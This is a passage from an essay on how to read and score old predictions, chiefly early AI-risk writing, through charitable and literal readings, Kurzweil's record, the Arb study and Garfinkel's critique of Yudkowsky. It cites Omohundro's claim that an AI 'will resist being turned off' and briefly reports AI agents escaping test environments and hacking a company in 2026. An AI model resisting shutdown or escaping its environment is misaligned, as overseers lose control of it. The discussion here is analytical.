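An author whose forecast has failed may be tempted to call it an illustration once people accept that illustrations can't fail. Armstrong and his co-authors warn against something similar, citing Schopenhauer's list of rhetorical tricks, which begins with stretching an opponent's claim and narrowing one's own. Relabelling a forecast as an illustration narrows the claim without changing its wording. This is a form of motte-and-bailey, in which someone asserts a bold claim and defends a modest one. Critics can cheat in the other direction by treating a parable or a conditional statement as a forecast.

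Dates and probabilities are the easiest signs to check when deciding whether a passage is a prediction. A story about the hazards of new technology doesn't need the words "no later than 2010", or the "no more than a 30% chance" of survival that Yudkowsky gave humanity in 1999. But the numbers have to be about the real world, unlike the average IQ of 140 in *That Alien Message*, which is part of the setting.

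The advice an author based on a claim also helps show what kind of claim it was. As Garfinkel understands it, the nanotechnology forecast was a substantial part of the case for founding Yudkowsky's institute, which at first aimed to build a superintelligence in time to manage the danger. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* likewise describes him as urging people to rush. It would be very odd to take on a project like that because of a parable. Omohundro's advice that builders design their systems carefully is weaker evidence, because it would be sensible whether the drives were likely or merely possible.

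Allies' summaries are useful evidence because allies, unlike critics, have little reason to exaggerate a claim. In the MIRI paper *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares summarised Omohundro as arguing that sufficiently advanced systems of any design "would, by default, have incentives" to gather resources. They agreed with him, and they read him as saying what would happen rather than what could. They did soften his claim slightly by referring to incentives, since a system can have an incentive and not act on it.

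Even with these signs, a passage may belong to more than one kind. Omohundro's chess robot is best read as an illustration, because he gave no date for it and introduced it to make a general argument concrete. The absence of such a robot therefore doesn't count against him, even though he said flatly that it "will resist being turned off". But the robot illustrates a general conditional claim, and a counterexample to that claim would still count against him.

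## Charitable and literal readings

Even when a reader has the right text and knows what kind of claim it makes, the words may allow more than one reading. In October 2000 the Singularity Institute denied that general intelligence would appear "if we simply add enough data or computing power". This could mean that more data and faster machines would not be enough without some new ideas. It could also mean that general intelligence would depend mainly on brilliant design, with data and computing power secondary. The success of language models supports the first claim, since their developers did need new ideas, such as ways to train a model on people's ratings of its answers. But it counts against the second, since a fairly simple method worked once developers gave it enough text and hardware.

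A charitable reading is the interpretation that makes the author seem most reasonable or most nearly right, within what the words allow. A literal reading holds the author to the ordinary meaning of the words at the time of writing. People who ask for charity can cite the "principle of charity" in philosophy, but the philosophers who developed it were working on other problems and disagreed over whether to make a speaker reasonable or right.

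### Where the principle of charity came from

N. L. Wilson named the principle of charity in 1959, while trying to explain how a name comes to refer to a particular person. In his example, retold in a history of the idea by Siantonas (2023), a man called Charles makes five statements about "Caesar": he conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was addicted to a certain construction in Latin grammar, was murdered on the Ides of March and was married to Boudica. Julius Caesar fits four of these and someone else fits the fifth. Wilson's rule was to pick whoever makes the most of Charles's statements true, so Charles means Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage. The rule ignores how Charles came by his beliefs. Siantonas points out that he might have memorised eight sentences, half of them false, and luckily forgotten most of the false ones.

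W. V. Quine took up the idea in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist translating the language of a remote tribe without a dictionary or an interpreter. If the translation has the whole tribe contradicting itself, the translation is probably wrong, because "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". Quine is comparing two probabilities, and his point applies only to startling errors. The tribe could be badly wrong about the origin of the stars without giving the linguist reason to doubt the translation.

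Donald Davidson gave charity a much larger role in 1973. In his example, an interpreter hears a man called Kurt say "Es regnet" and must work out both what Kurt believes and what his words mean. Davidson's solution was to assume that Kurt's beliefs are mostly true and use that assumption to work out what his words mean. If Kurt says "Es regnet" when and only when it is raining nearby, it probably means that it's raining. Lewiński's *The Paradox of Charity* (2012) quotes Davidson's instruction that interpreters should count speakers as correct wherever they plausibly can, judging this by "our own view of what is right". Davidson allowed for explicable mistakes, but he once suggested that nobody had ever really believed the earth was flat, arguing that a person so wrong about the earth might not be talking about the earth at all.

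Also in 1973, Richard Grandy proposed an alternative, the principle of humanity, under which interpreters ask what they would have believed and said in the speaker's position. In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man isn't a philosopher, but a philosopher is drinking a martini in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who wants to make Paul's sentence true has to say that he meant the man in the garden. Grandy's interpreter correctly says that Paul meant the man in front of him and was mistaken.

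Stevens (2021) explains in *Charity for moral reasons?* that these philosophers were asking how to understand people when we know neither their beliefs nor their language. They weren't grading predictions, and Yudkowsky's critics already know his language. The assumption that people are mostly right is also much safer for the beliefs Davidson had in mind, such as whether it is raining nearby, than for predictions about machines that don't exist yet, where nobody has a comparable record.

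Michael Scriven offered a version closer to everyday argument in 1976, when he advised critics to make the best possible interpretation of what they were criticising. He thought this was fair, and also prudent because an author can easily reword a badly put argument to escape an objection. His advice is much more useful for judging whether an argument for AI risk is sound today than for judging whether its author foresaw anything. Ralph Johnson, another writer on argument, complained that a critic who follows Scriven ends up constructing the argument for its author: "This is not charity; it is welfare!" The same problem arises with "steelmanning", or answering the strongest version of an opponent's case, which *A New Approach to Charity* links to Scriven's advice. If a critic repairs an old argument about AI and the repaired version holds up, that's a reason to worry about AI, but the original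 author shouldn't get credit for the critic's work.

### Charity after the outcome is known

In 2026, "our own view of what is right" includes what happened. A reader who follows Davidson's instruction will therefore choose the reading of the institute's denial that came true over the one that held up less well. The reader then credits the author with a success, but would have done the same if events had gone the other way, by choosing the other reading.

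Choosing a charitable reading after the outcome is known can raise an author's score even when the predictions were guesses. Suppose an author makes ten predictions by guesswork, each with two possible readings, and each reading has an independent 50 per cent chance of coming true. A reviewer who chooses the readings in advance should expect five successes. A reviewer who chooses charitably afterwards will count a failure only when both readings fail, which happens a quarter of the time, and so should expect seven and a half. With three readings for each prediction, the figure is 8.75.

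Historians of philosophy do something very similar. Melamed (2013), in *Charitable Interpretations and the Political Domestication of Spinoza*, describes how Jonathan Bennett interpreted Spinoza's "modes", the things that Spinoza thought depend on the one basic substance. In 1984 Bennett denied that modes were tropes (particular instances of properties, such as the redness of one apple) because he thought tropes were nonsense. By 2001 he accepted tropes and thought that Spinoza's modes were tropes. Melamed asks whether Bennett's change of mind had changed Spinoza's 1677 book.

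LSE's *How Should We Interpret Dead Philosophers?* identifies two assumptions behind the idea that a charitable reading recovers what an author meant: readers agree on which reading is the good one, and the author meant that one. With philosophers, the first assumption is doubtful because people disagree about which views are good. With predictions, it often looks safe because everyone can see which reading came true, and this may make charity seem more objective than it is. The second assumption is no safer for predictions than for philosophy. That a claim came true in 2023 is very weak evidence that somebody meant it in 2000, unless there is independent reason to think the author was good at forecasting, which is usually what is in dispute.

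Even if the author meant the true reading, their reasons for believing it still matter. People sometimes praise Leibniz for anticipating the theory of relativity, because he held that space and time are relative. Melamed calls the agreement a coincidence, since Leibniz didn't believe in an upper limit to velocity and his reasons were not the ones that make the theory true. An AI writer who predicted the right thing for an unrelated reason deserves some credit, but that success gives us little reason to trust their next prediction.

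Grandy's version avoids most of this if readers imagine themselves in the author's position at the time of writing. In 2000, computers had been getting faster for decades without becoming generally intelligent. A sensible person could easily have concluded that design was the bottleneck, so readers don't need to defend the institute by choosing the weaker reading of its claim. It may have held a reasonable belief that turned out to be wrong. Siantonas makes a similar point against Davidson about the flat earth. Until someone had compared the stars visible from distant places, believing that the earth was flat wasn't especially unreasonable, so there's no reason to deny that people believed it.

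However, the imagined sensible person has to share the author's known peculiarities. All the evidence is that Yudkowsky meant his 1999 prediction of a nanotechnological war before 2015. Few well-informed people at the time would have expected one, so a reader who imagines a typical expert might wrongly conclude that he can't have meant it. Melamed warns that charitable readers become deaf to people whose intuitions differ from their own, and some of the early AI writers had very unusual intuitions.

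### Skinner's warning about later ideas

A reader can also credit an author with ideas that nobody had yet. Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought at Cambridge, criticized this habit in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969). One of his examples was Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer who made remarks, borrowed from Aristotle, about a ruler's executive role and the people's role in making laws. Modern scholars had argued over whether Marsilius held the doctrine of the separation of powers. Skinner thought this debate was meaningless because the doctrine grew out of an argument about the fall of the Roman Republic that people first made some two centuries after Marsilius died, so he cannot have meant to contribute to it. Skinner argued more generally that it is wrong to describe authors as doing something if they could not have understood the description.

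Skinner still allowed people to discuss a text's later importance. According to Asard, in *Quentin Skinner and His Critics*, he thought it might be legitimate to call Locke a founder of liberalism, but not to say that Locke intended to found it.

By Skinner's standard, nobody in 2003 or 2007 could have intended to write about inner alignment as such, because the term came later. But people often have an idea before there is a word for it, so a ban on new words would be too strict. J. G. A. Pocock, a historian with similar concerns, had a more useful test. James Alexander reports in *The Triumvirate of the Cambridge School* that Pocock let historians use any abstraction they liked if they could show independently that the thinkers they studied had used it at the time. For inner alignment, a defender would need to quote an old passage in which a system does well in training but learns to pursue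 something other than what its designers rewarded, like the maze program that heads for green things. An author who wrote only that an AI had a bad goal, without explaining how it came to have that goal, left the question open.

Sometimes a later idea fits poorly with the rest of an early text. In 2003, Bostrom recommended a "declarative" goal-structure, in which a machine's goal is whatever its programmers write down. They may write down the wrong goal, but this design leaves little room for a failure of inner alignment.

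Critics of the early writers can also make the errors that Skinner described. One, which he called the mythology of doctrines, includes treating a scattered remark as an author's settled theory. For example, a critic might present "I'm no fan of neurons", a remark from a blog comment, as Yudkowsky's theory of neural networks. Another is the mythology of coherence, the assumption that an author's works must all fit together. Skinner noted that scholars who treat Locke as a liberal throughout have to ignore the markedly authoritarian views in his early writings. Yudkowsky's views at 19 and at 29 also differ, so an apparent contradiction between them may be a real one.

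Skinner also made the much stronger claim that old texts address only their own questions and never ours. Historians have disputed his approach since at least 1970, when Margaret Leslie published "In Defence of Anachronism", and a 2026 volume edited by Blau includes a rejoinder by Skinner. The stronger claim doesn't fit the AI disputes very well, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom are alive and still working on much the same questions, whereas Marsilius wrote 700 years ago. The narrower warning against crediting authors with intentions they could not have had doesn't depend on the stronger claim.

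### For and against literal reading

The best argument for reading literally is that most readers had only the words. Someone deciding in 2000 whether to give money to the Singularity Institute could not read an explanation its founders wrote twenty years later. People gave money, changed careers and formed opinions about AI because of what they read. If the ordinary meaning of the text was wrong, it misled them, even if the author meant something else.

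Literal reading also makes it easier to hold everybody to the same standard, because people tend to read writers they admire more charitably. Melamed quotes two scholars who won't attribute "tremendously implausible" views to great dead philosophers without strong textual evidence, and replies that nobody should attribute any view to anyone without it. In an argument about AI, a reader who admires Yudkowsky might look for a sense in which he was right about neural networks, but read Steven Pinker's dismissals of AI risk literally. Another reader might do the reverse. The two would disagree about who had the better record even if they agreed about every event since 1996.

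When two people are arguing, being charitable to one can easily mean being uncharitable to the other, which Lewiński calls the paradox of charity. If Yudkowsky's old essays were always about whether an AI would care about human values, Barnett misread them and his criticism fails, but if he read them correctly, MIRI's reply fails. A judge who gives Yudkowsky the benefit of the doubt therefore takes it away from Barnett. Lewiński would restrict charity to doubts that nobody can resolve by other means, and even then would extend it to only one side, depending on the purpose of the discussion.

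A lot of early writing on AI risk was informal. Yudkowsky wrote much of it as blog posts and comments for people who had read his other posts. A writer addressing such readers may say that something will "never" work and mean that it won't work any time soon, and they will understand. An outsider who reads "never" literally fifteen years later has probably misunderstood the writer.

Authors also use ordinary words in special senses that they explain nearby, as Yudkowsky did with "failing" and Omohundro with "drive". Sometimes the missing context is outside the text. Machiavelli advised princes to learn when not to be virtuous, and Skinner argued that this advice attacked the conventions of a genre of advice books for princes. A reader who knows only *The Prince* can understand every word of it without recognizing the attack.

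Reading literally does not correct for cherry-picking. An author who has published hundreds of posts will have written some foolish sentences, and a critic can select those and quote them accurately.

These are good objections to careless literal reading. Most of them call for more context, not for choosing the interpretation that came true. Trudy Govier, who has written extensively on charity in argument, distinguishes the strong charity that Scriven recommended from a "truistic" kind, which is just careful attention to things like irony and qualifications. A literal reading should include truistic charity. Someone compiling a forecasting record should start with what an attentive reader of the time would have taken the words to mean, and keep strong charity for deciding whether the argument is any good now.

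### Rules for choosing a reading

The most obvious safeguard is to choose a reading before looking at the outcome, by writing down which events would make the claim true and which would make it false. This works well when the claim is obscure or the scorer doesn't know the field, but badly for the claims people most want to score. Everyone knows that neural networks succeeded, and the people in Fischhoff's experiments could not set aside an outcome even when he asked them to. In such cases it is better to use a reading that somebody else wrote down before the event. For instance, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's summary of Omohundro is older than today's AI agents, so their behaviour can't have influenced it.

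Reviews, replies and blog comments help show how readers understood a text at the time, especially if the author responded to them. For example, Yudkowsky's reply of "Well said" to a commenter in 2010 is some evidence of his own view as well as the commenter's. Silence is harder to interpret, since an author may not have seen a comment or may not have bothered to correct it. This approach fails if no readers left a record, and it can mislead if those who did were all enthusiasts or all opponents. Readers at the time could also have misunderstood the text.

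An author's other writings from the same years often help more in choosing between readings. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan, which bears on the institute's denial, expected a seed AI to depend on brilliant design rather than on simple principles and a lot of hardware. This favours the reading that design mattered most, which has aged worse. By October 2000 he had declared much of the plan obsolete, but he did so because he now understood better how to design a seed AI, which hardly suggests that he had come to think design less important. The evidence is not conclusive, because the archived page doesn't establish who wrote it. A defender could also deny that today's systems have general intelligence, but that would be a disagreement about the outcome rather than the reading.

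This method assumes that the author was consistent, an assumption Skinner criticized as the mythology of coherence. It is safest with texts written around the same time for similar readers. Someone's 2008 post or joke among friends is weak evidence of what they meant in a 2016 book chapter.

If two readings remain plausible, a scorer can report a result under each to show readers how much depends on the choice. But this makes it easy to avoid judgement, and listing a far-fetched reading alongside a plausible one can make it look more credible than it is. The combinations also multiply quickly, since five ambiguous predictions with two readings each can produce 32 different records. So it makes sense to include only readings that have some support in the wording and the context, and to apply the same policy to every prediction by every author.

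Some people will still want a single verdict on a sentence that could equally well mean either of two things. If the sentence is part of an argument, it is reasonable to discuss the more plausible version. In a prediction, though, the ambiguity is itself a fault, because readers at the time couldn't have known which of the two events to prepare for. The author should therefore get little credit if one of them happened, and a critic shouldn't make much of it if the other didn't.

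## Scoring old predictions under each reading

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Ray Kurzweil made many predictions about life in 2009. By his own count, 86 per cent were correct or nearly so. One group of volunteers put the figure at 42 per cent and another at 30 per cent. They all had the same text, so the gap comes from how they interpreted it, how they divided it into separate predictions and what they thought 2009 was like.

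### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions. He called 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The entirely correct predictions make up 78 per cent of the total, and adding the essentially correct ones raises the share to 86 per cent.

Kurzweil mostly used "essentially correct" for predictions that had not come true by the end of 2009 but probably would within a year or two. He thought they deserved credit because the book had arranged its predictions by decade, and because his critics had said these things would take many decades or never happen. He takes the same view of his bet with the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass for a person in conversation (the Turing test). If a computer first passes in 2033, Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil says his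 own vision of the future will still have been essentially correct. That is a fair defence of his general picture, but a prediction that comes true late is still wrong about the date.

Some of the predictions Kurzweil called entirely correct also need a generous reading. He had written that most portable computers would not have keyboards. Laptops still had them in 2009, but he counted phones, cameras, music players and game players as portable computers. He pointed out that the original passage described devices that make phone calls, access the Web and give directions. That description supports counting phones but hardly supports counting cameras.

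Stuart Armstrong, who led the 2014 paper on famous AI predictions, wanted other people to score Kurzweil's predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (Armstrong, 2013) describes how he split them into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each rated statements in a different random order, on a five-point scale from true to false. The nine volunteers made 531 ratings in total, with one person rating all 172 statements and another only 10.

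Armstrong told the volunteers to work out what vague words such as "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and to give Kurzweil no benefit of the doubt. A prediction also had to be clear enough that someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. These instructions amount to a careful literal reading. The volunteers were to judge only whether a statement was true, so an obvious prediction counted as much as a surprising one.

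*Assessing Kurzweil: the results* reports that 42 per cent of the ratings were true or weakly true and 46 per cent were false or weakly false. A separate group on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points, had nearly the same instructions but could choose which statements to rate. Of their 204 ratings, 30 per cent were on the true side and 57 per cent on the false side.

Late predictions explain little of the gap between these figures and Kurzweil's, because Armstrong had allowed them until 2011 to come true. Kurzweil had accused earlier critics of cherry-picking, but that also explains little of the gap, since the statements covered all his predictions for the year and the nine volunteers assessed them in random order. One commenter suggested that the volunteers might not have heard of the latest devices, while Kurzweil might have thought the devices were much more common than they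 were. Both could be true, and we can't tell from the totals which disagreements came from errors of fact and which from different readings of the predictions.

The score also depends on how the text is divided into predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports another of Kurzweil's own counts of the same book, in which he found 108 predictions and called 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94 per cent in total. Kurzweil had also written that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. A volunteer who was given this as two statements marked the first false and the second true, scoring one out of two. As a single prediction, it would have scored zero. Splitting can also lower an author's score, since several statements may depend on the same mistaken assumption and all fail together.

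Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, which he split into 105 statements. He received 3,078 ratings from 34 people, 24 of whom rated every statement. These predictions scored much worse than the earlier ones. About 52 per cent of the ratings were an outright "false", and ratings on the false side outnumbered those on the true side by almost three to one.

Armstrong also measured how far the raters disagreed, using the standard deviation, which on this scale is 0 if everyone gives the same rating and 2 if half say true and half say false. The average was 0.97. All the raters agreed that five statements were false, including one that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. They disagreed most, at 1.7, over a statement that computation was everywhere, so a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue". Armstrong suspected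 that they interpreted "everywhere" and "rarely" differently.

### Karnofsky and Luu on the science fiction writers

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future. He asked a consultancy, Arb Research, to score a new set of authors, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for entertaining fiction rather than for accurate forecasts. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction, extracted hundreds of predictions and marked each as right, wrong or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). Karnofsky reported on the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

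He left the ambiguous predictions and near misses out of his percentages. Putting them back shows how much depends on that choice:

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's score | If that group all failed | If that group all succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

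The way ambiguous predictions are counted affects the score more in small samples. Asimov made only ten predictions that were purely about technology, had a definite date and were hard to make at the time. Five were right, one was wrong and four were ambiguous or near misses. Karnofsky's method excludes those four and gives him 83 per cent, but he gets 50 per cent if they count as failures.

Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was quite impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. He called the three "fine" overall, but admitted he had no clear benchmark.

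Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about technology, published a much harsher assessment of futurists a few months later. Luu scored predictions strictly as written and gave Kurzweil about 7 per cent, or 4 out of 59. These predictions came from a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited for the 86 per cent figure, so they are not the same ones that Armstrong's volunteers rated. Luu accused Karnofsky of rounding up, partly because Karnofsky had dropped the near misses. Luu would count near misses as misses and leave out only ambiguous predictions. Arb put near misses and ambiguous predictions in one category, so the table can't give the exact scores under Luu's rule. Each author's score must fall between Karnofsky's figure and the score if every prediction in that category counted as a miss.

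That lowers Asimov's score by at most nine or ten percentage points. Arb and Luu disagree more over what counts as a prediction. Arb marked as unambiguously right the statement that the computer's ability to foster human creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Luu would leave it out of the total, because nothing could have shown it to be false. Luu is right about this one, because "may well" commits Asimov to very little and nobody could say when an ability had been used to its fullest.

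Luu also objected to how people had summarized Armstrong's results for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions. Of all the ratings, 12 per cent were "true", but if each statement gets the average of its ratings, rounded to the nearest point on the scale, only 3 of the 105 count as true. Luu called the 12 per cent figure meaningless, which seems too strong given that most raters covered every statement. Kurzweil does badly by either method, though averaging also reduces the share that is flatly false, from 52 per cent to about 30, because it pulls scores towards the middle of the scale.

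Arb offered small payments to readers who found errors, and one reader challenged its grade for Heinlein's 1949 prediction that a "giant radar net", run by an electronic brain, would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb had marked this as right, apparently because autopilots exist, but the reader thought Heinlein meant that a central computer would control the planes. Arb agreed to change the grade to ambiguous, though the reader still considered the prediction a complete miss. Heinlein's later comments support the reader. In 1980 he wrote that the automated system "ought to be built" and that computers should handle nearly all routine take-offs and landings, so he evidently didn't think autopilots had fulfilled his prediction.

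Karnofsky and Luu were also asking somewhat different questions. Karnofsky wanted to know whether people ever make interesting long-range predictions that come true, so he did not ask Arb to record how confident the forecasters had been. Confidence can change how a forecasting record is judged, as it did for *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. An older study judged about 45 per cent of the book's forecasts accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, believed Kahn and Wiener had been 90 to 95 per cent confident, and concluded that they were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky thought 45 per cent was a respectable result for interesting forecasts, even if Kahn and Wiener had been too sure of them.

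### Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's failures

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* is mainly about confidence. By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Ben Garfinkel worried that people were adopting this view because it was Yudkowsky's. Garfinkel wrote it to show that Yudkowsky had a mixed record and tended to express dramatic views too confidently.

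Garfinkel gave six examples and thought only the first two fairly clear-cut. These were the 1999 forecast about nanotechnology and the belief, around 2001, that Yudkowsky's small team had a good chance of building a transhuman AI by about 2010. Garfinkel noted that the institute had also started developing a programming language, Flare, for this purpose. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language".

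The third example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky said he tended to picture a small team with a few deep insights going down into a basement and creating an AI that could reprogram itself. When Hanson pressed him, he suggested that economic output might plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week, once the AI had nanotechnology. The leading AI systems came from large companies with enormous computing power, so the prediction about a small team looks wrong. Nobody has yet built an AI that could test the rest. A scorer who treats the scenario as one prediction will say it has already failed, while one who splits it will mark the small team as a failure and leave the rest open.

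The remaining examples are not really predictions. Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had important gaps, that he had relied too heavily on "coherence arguments", and that he had never publicly taken his mixed record into account. Yudkowsky had disowned his work from before 2003, but Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's writing about those mistakes mainly explained why Yudkowsky had been slow to worry about AI.

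Garfinkel picked the failures, and he acknowledged that his examples were cherry-picked and that a fuller survey would surely leave a better impression. We therefore can't calculate a success rate from his list. If Yudkowsky made four comparable predictions and two failed, he was right half the time, but if he made twenty with the same two failures, he was right 90 per cent of the time. The list does show that he has been confidently and badly wrong about a technology he had thought about a great deal. That is a good reason not to accept his estimates on trust, but it is much weaker evidence that he is generally overconfident. To judge that, we would also need to count the times he was confident and right.

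Another objection is that Yudkowsky was very young when he made the nanotechnology forecast. Garfinkel accepted that it might be unfair to bring up something written at about twenty, but thought it was still informative. The forecast closely resembles Yudkowsky's later view of AI, since in both he gave an unusually high chance of disaster from a new technology, and he was already deeply involved in the subject when he made it. The objection also doesn't apply to the later examples, since he was 29 when he debated Hanson and in his thirties when he gave the 2016 talk that Garfinkel cites for the coherence arguments.

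These arguments rest on the kind of theorem Omohundro used, which shows that an agent can be exploited unless it acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for each trade it prefers. Someone can keep trading it the three fruits in turn, taking three pennies each round. On a strong reading, Yudkowsky was claiming that any sufficiently advanced AI will avoid such losses and must therefore pursue some goal in the world, perhaps a dangerous one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this doesn't follow, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches is maximizing a function that gives high scores to twitching.

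A more charitable reading assumes an AI that already cares about results in the world, and predicts that it will pursue them more consistently as it becomes more capable. Shah's objection doesn't refute that. But the argument needs a separate reason to expect an AI to care about results, so by itself it supports the case for danger much less. Garfinkel acknowledged that this example counts against Yudkowsky only if the critique is sound. Neither reading should get a grade in a forecasting record, because the dispute is over whether an argument is valid, and no event has settled it.

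Garfinkel thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that he would eventually want to correct something in the post. He had not fully read, or not recently reread, some of the long pieces he described, and Yudkowsky had not had time to check the post. After the discussion, Garfinkel added a link at the top to his reflections on what the post had got right and wrong, and another beside the coherence example to what he called a useful clarification by Shah. Anyone who cites the post should read both and be especially careful with the coherence example.

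### Using a language model as the grader

Scoring by hand is slow (Arb's project took about eight person-weeks), so Jonny Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, tested whether a language model could do part of the work. He gave OpenAI models a newspaper article by Asimov and asked them to extract the predictions and score them on Arb's scale. In a typical run, the model found 15 predictions. He could match 10 of them to Arb's, and 7 of those had the same score. The model's scores were generally harsher, and Spicer adjusted his instructions several times to bring them closer to Arb's. This makes the agreement less impressive, since he was partly adjusting the model to match the graders he was comparing it with.

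In the summer of 2026, after AI agents had escaped from OpenAI's test environments and hacked another company, Muehlhauser used Anthropic's Claude to grade the early AI risk writers. Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI in the early 2010s, gave Claude four texts from before 2015: Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter, Omohundro's paper on AI drives, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and a 2013 conversation between himself, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei.

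For each text, he asked Claude roughly how accurate or prescient it seemed, and which claims were most clearly false or badly calibrated. He then told Claude to look for problems in its findings and fix them. He did not otherwise steer the assessments, and he did not check them.

Muehlhauser summarized each assessment in one line. Yudkowsky's chapter and Bostrom's book both got the general form of the problem mostly right and the technology mostly wrong. Some of Omohundro's drives had appeared, although AI systems were not built the way he had expected. Claude's main conclusion about the 2013 conversation was that Yudkowsky was "simultaneously the most wrong and the most prescient person in the room".

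The instructions did not tell Claude which reading to use, and the verdicts seem to mix two. Early writers can be right about the general problem on a broad, charitable reading, which counts a warning as correct if today's dangers resemble it. They are wrong about the technology on a literal reading, which compares the machines they described with the ones people built. Both judgements may be fair, but the overall verdict then depends on how much weight each gets. The verdict on Omohundro is also easy to misread, because the drives that have appeared in some systems support only the weaker version of his thesis.

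A model that already knows what happened is prone to hindsight bias, as a person is, and telling it to ignore the outcome may not help. It has probably also read later arguments about these texts, so it may mistake a later restatement for what the original said. Muehlhauser was assessing a movement he had belonged to, and one of his texts was a conversation he took part in. Amodei, who also took part, now runs the company that makes Claude. None of this shows that the verdicts are wrong, and Claude was willing to call Yudkowsky wrong. But four texts from one side, with no comparison group, can't show that their authors foresaw more than other people did.

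The details are more useful than the verdict. A model can search a long book for forgotten claims and quote the passages that seem to have failed, and a reader can then check each quote against the text. The blogger jefftk (2026) did something closer to this in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He himself read the 1964 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, discussed it with Claude, and put the technical points he couldn't judge in an appendix marked as Claude's. He had only ever seen people cite one paragraph of the paper, in which Good predicts an "intelligence explosion". But in the paper's first sentence, Good says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which someone who knew only the famous paragraph would be unlikely to guess.

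A model's overall grade would be more informative if the model also graded texts by critics of AI risk from the same years, with the same instructions and the authors' names removed. It would also help to get the readings from a model whose training data ended before the event in question. That could work for the hacking in 2026, but it would be much harder for the success of neural networks, because any good language model was trained after people already knew about it.

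### A scoring sheet

To score an author, a reader can put each claim in its own row of a table. The example below uses claims from this section and earlier ones. Each claim has two grades, the first for the literal reading and the second for the charitable reading.

| Claim | Kind | Made, and due | Literal reading | Charitable reading | Outcome | Grades | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
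| Kurzweil: most portable computers have no keyboard | Dated forecast | 1999, for 2009 | Most laptops and similar machines have none | Most portable devices containing a computer have none | Laptops kept theirs; many smaller devices had none | Wrong / right | Split: Kurzweil said right, a critic said wrong |
| Heinlein: a "giant radar net" controls all aircraft | Dated forecast | 1949, for 2000 | One automatic system controls every flight | Computers do much of the flying | Autopilots were common, but people still directed traffic | Wrong / right | Split: Arb moved from right to ambiguous, a reader said wrong |
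| Yudkowsky: transformative nanotechnology arrives | Dated forecast | 1999, by 2010 | As written | The same | It did not arrive | Wrong / wrong | Only Garfinkel |
| Singularity Institute: adding data and computing power won't produce general intelligence | Conditional | 2000, no date | Brilliant design matters most | Some new ideas are also needed | A fairly simple method worked at great scale, with some new ideas | Mostly wrong / right | No independent raters |
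| Omohundro: advanced AI systems have certain drives | Conditional | 2007, no date | They will, unless builders counteract them | They can | Some systems have shown some of the drives | Open / right | Only Claude, on a broad reading |

None of the four graded claims was right on the literal readings, while four of the five were right on the charitable readings. These totals don't measure anyone's record, because the claims were chosen to show how far the readings can differ. To assess a record, a scorer should take every prediction in a text, or a random sample, and decide how to split compound claims before grading any of them.

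The columns for the readings should be complete before anyone fills in the outcome, and ideally different people should do the two jobs. The outcome needs its own source, such as sales figures for the keyboards, so that a dispute about facts doesn't turn into one about wording. It can be a matter of degree. For instance, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the pace they had forecast.

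If the text allows it, it is also worth adding columns for how confident the author was and how surprising the claim was at the time. A failed prediction made with 60 per cent confidence is a much smaller mistake than one made with 99 per cent. Arb rated surprise from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no existing trend behind it. Heinlein got 32 per cent of his predictions right by Karnofsky's method, but only 1 of the 17 that Arb rated 4 or 5. Asimov did slightly better on his predictions rated 4 or 5 than on the rest.

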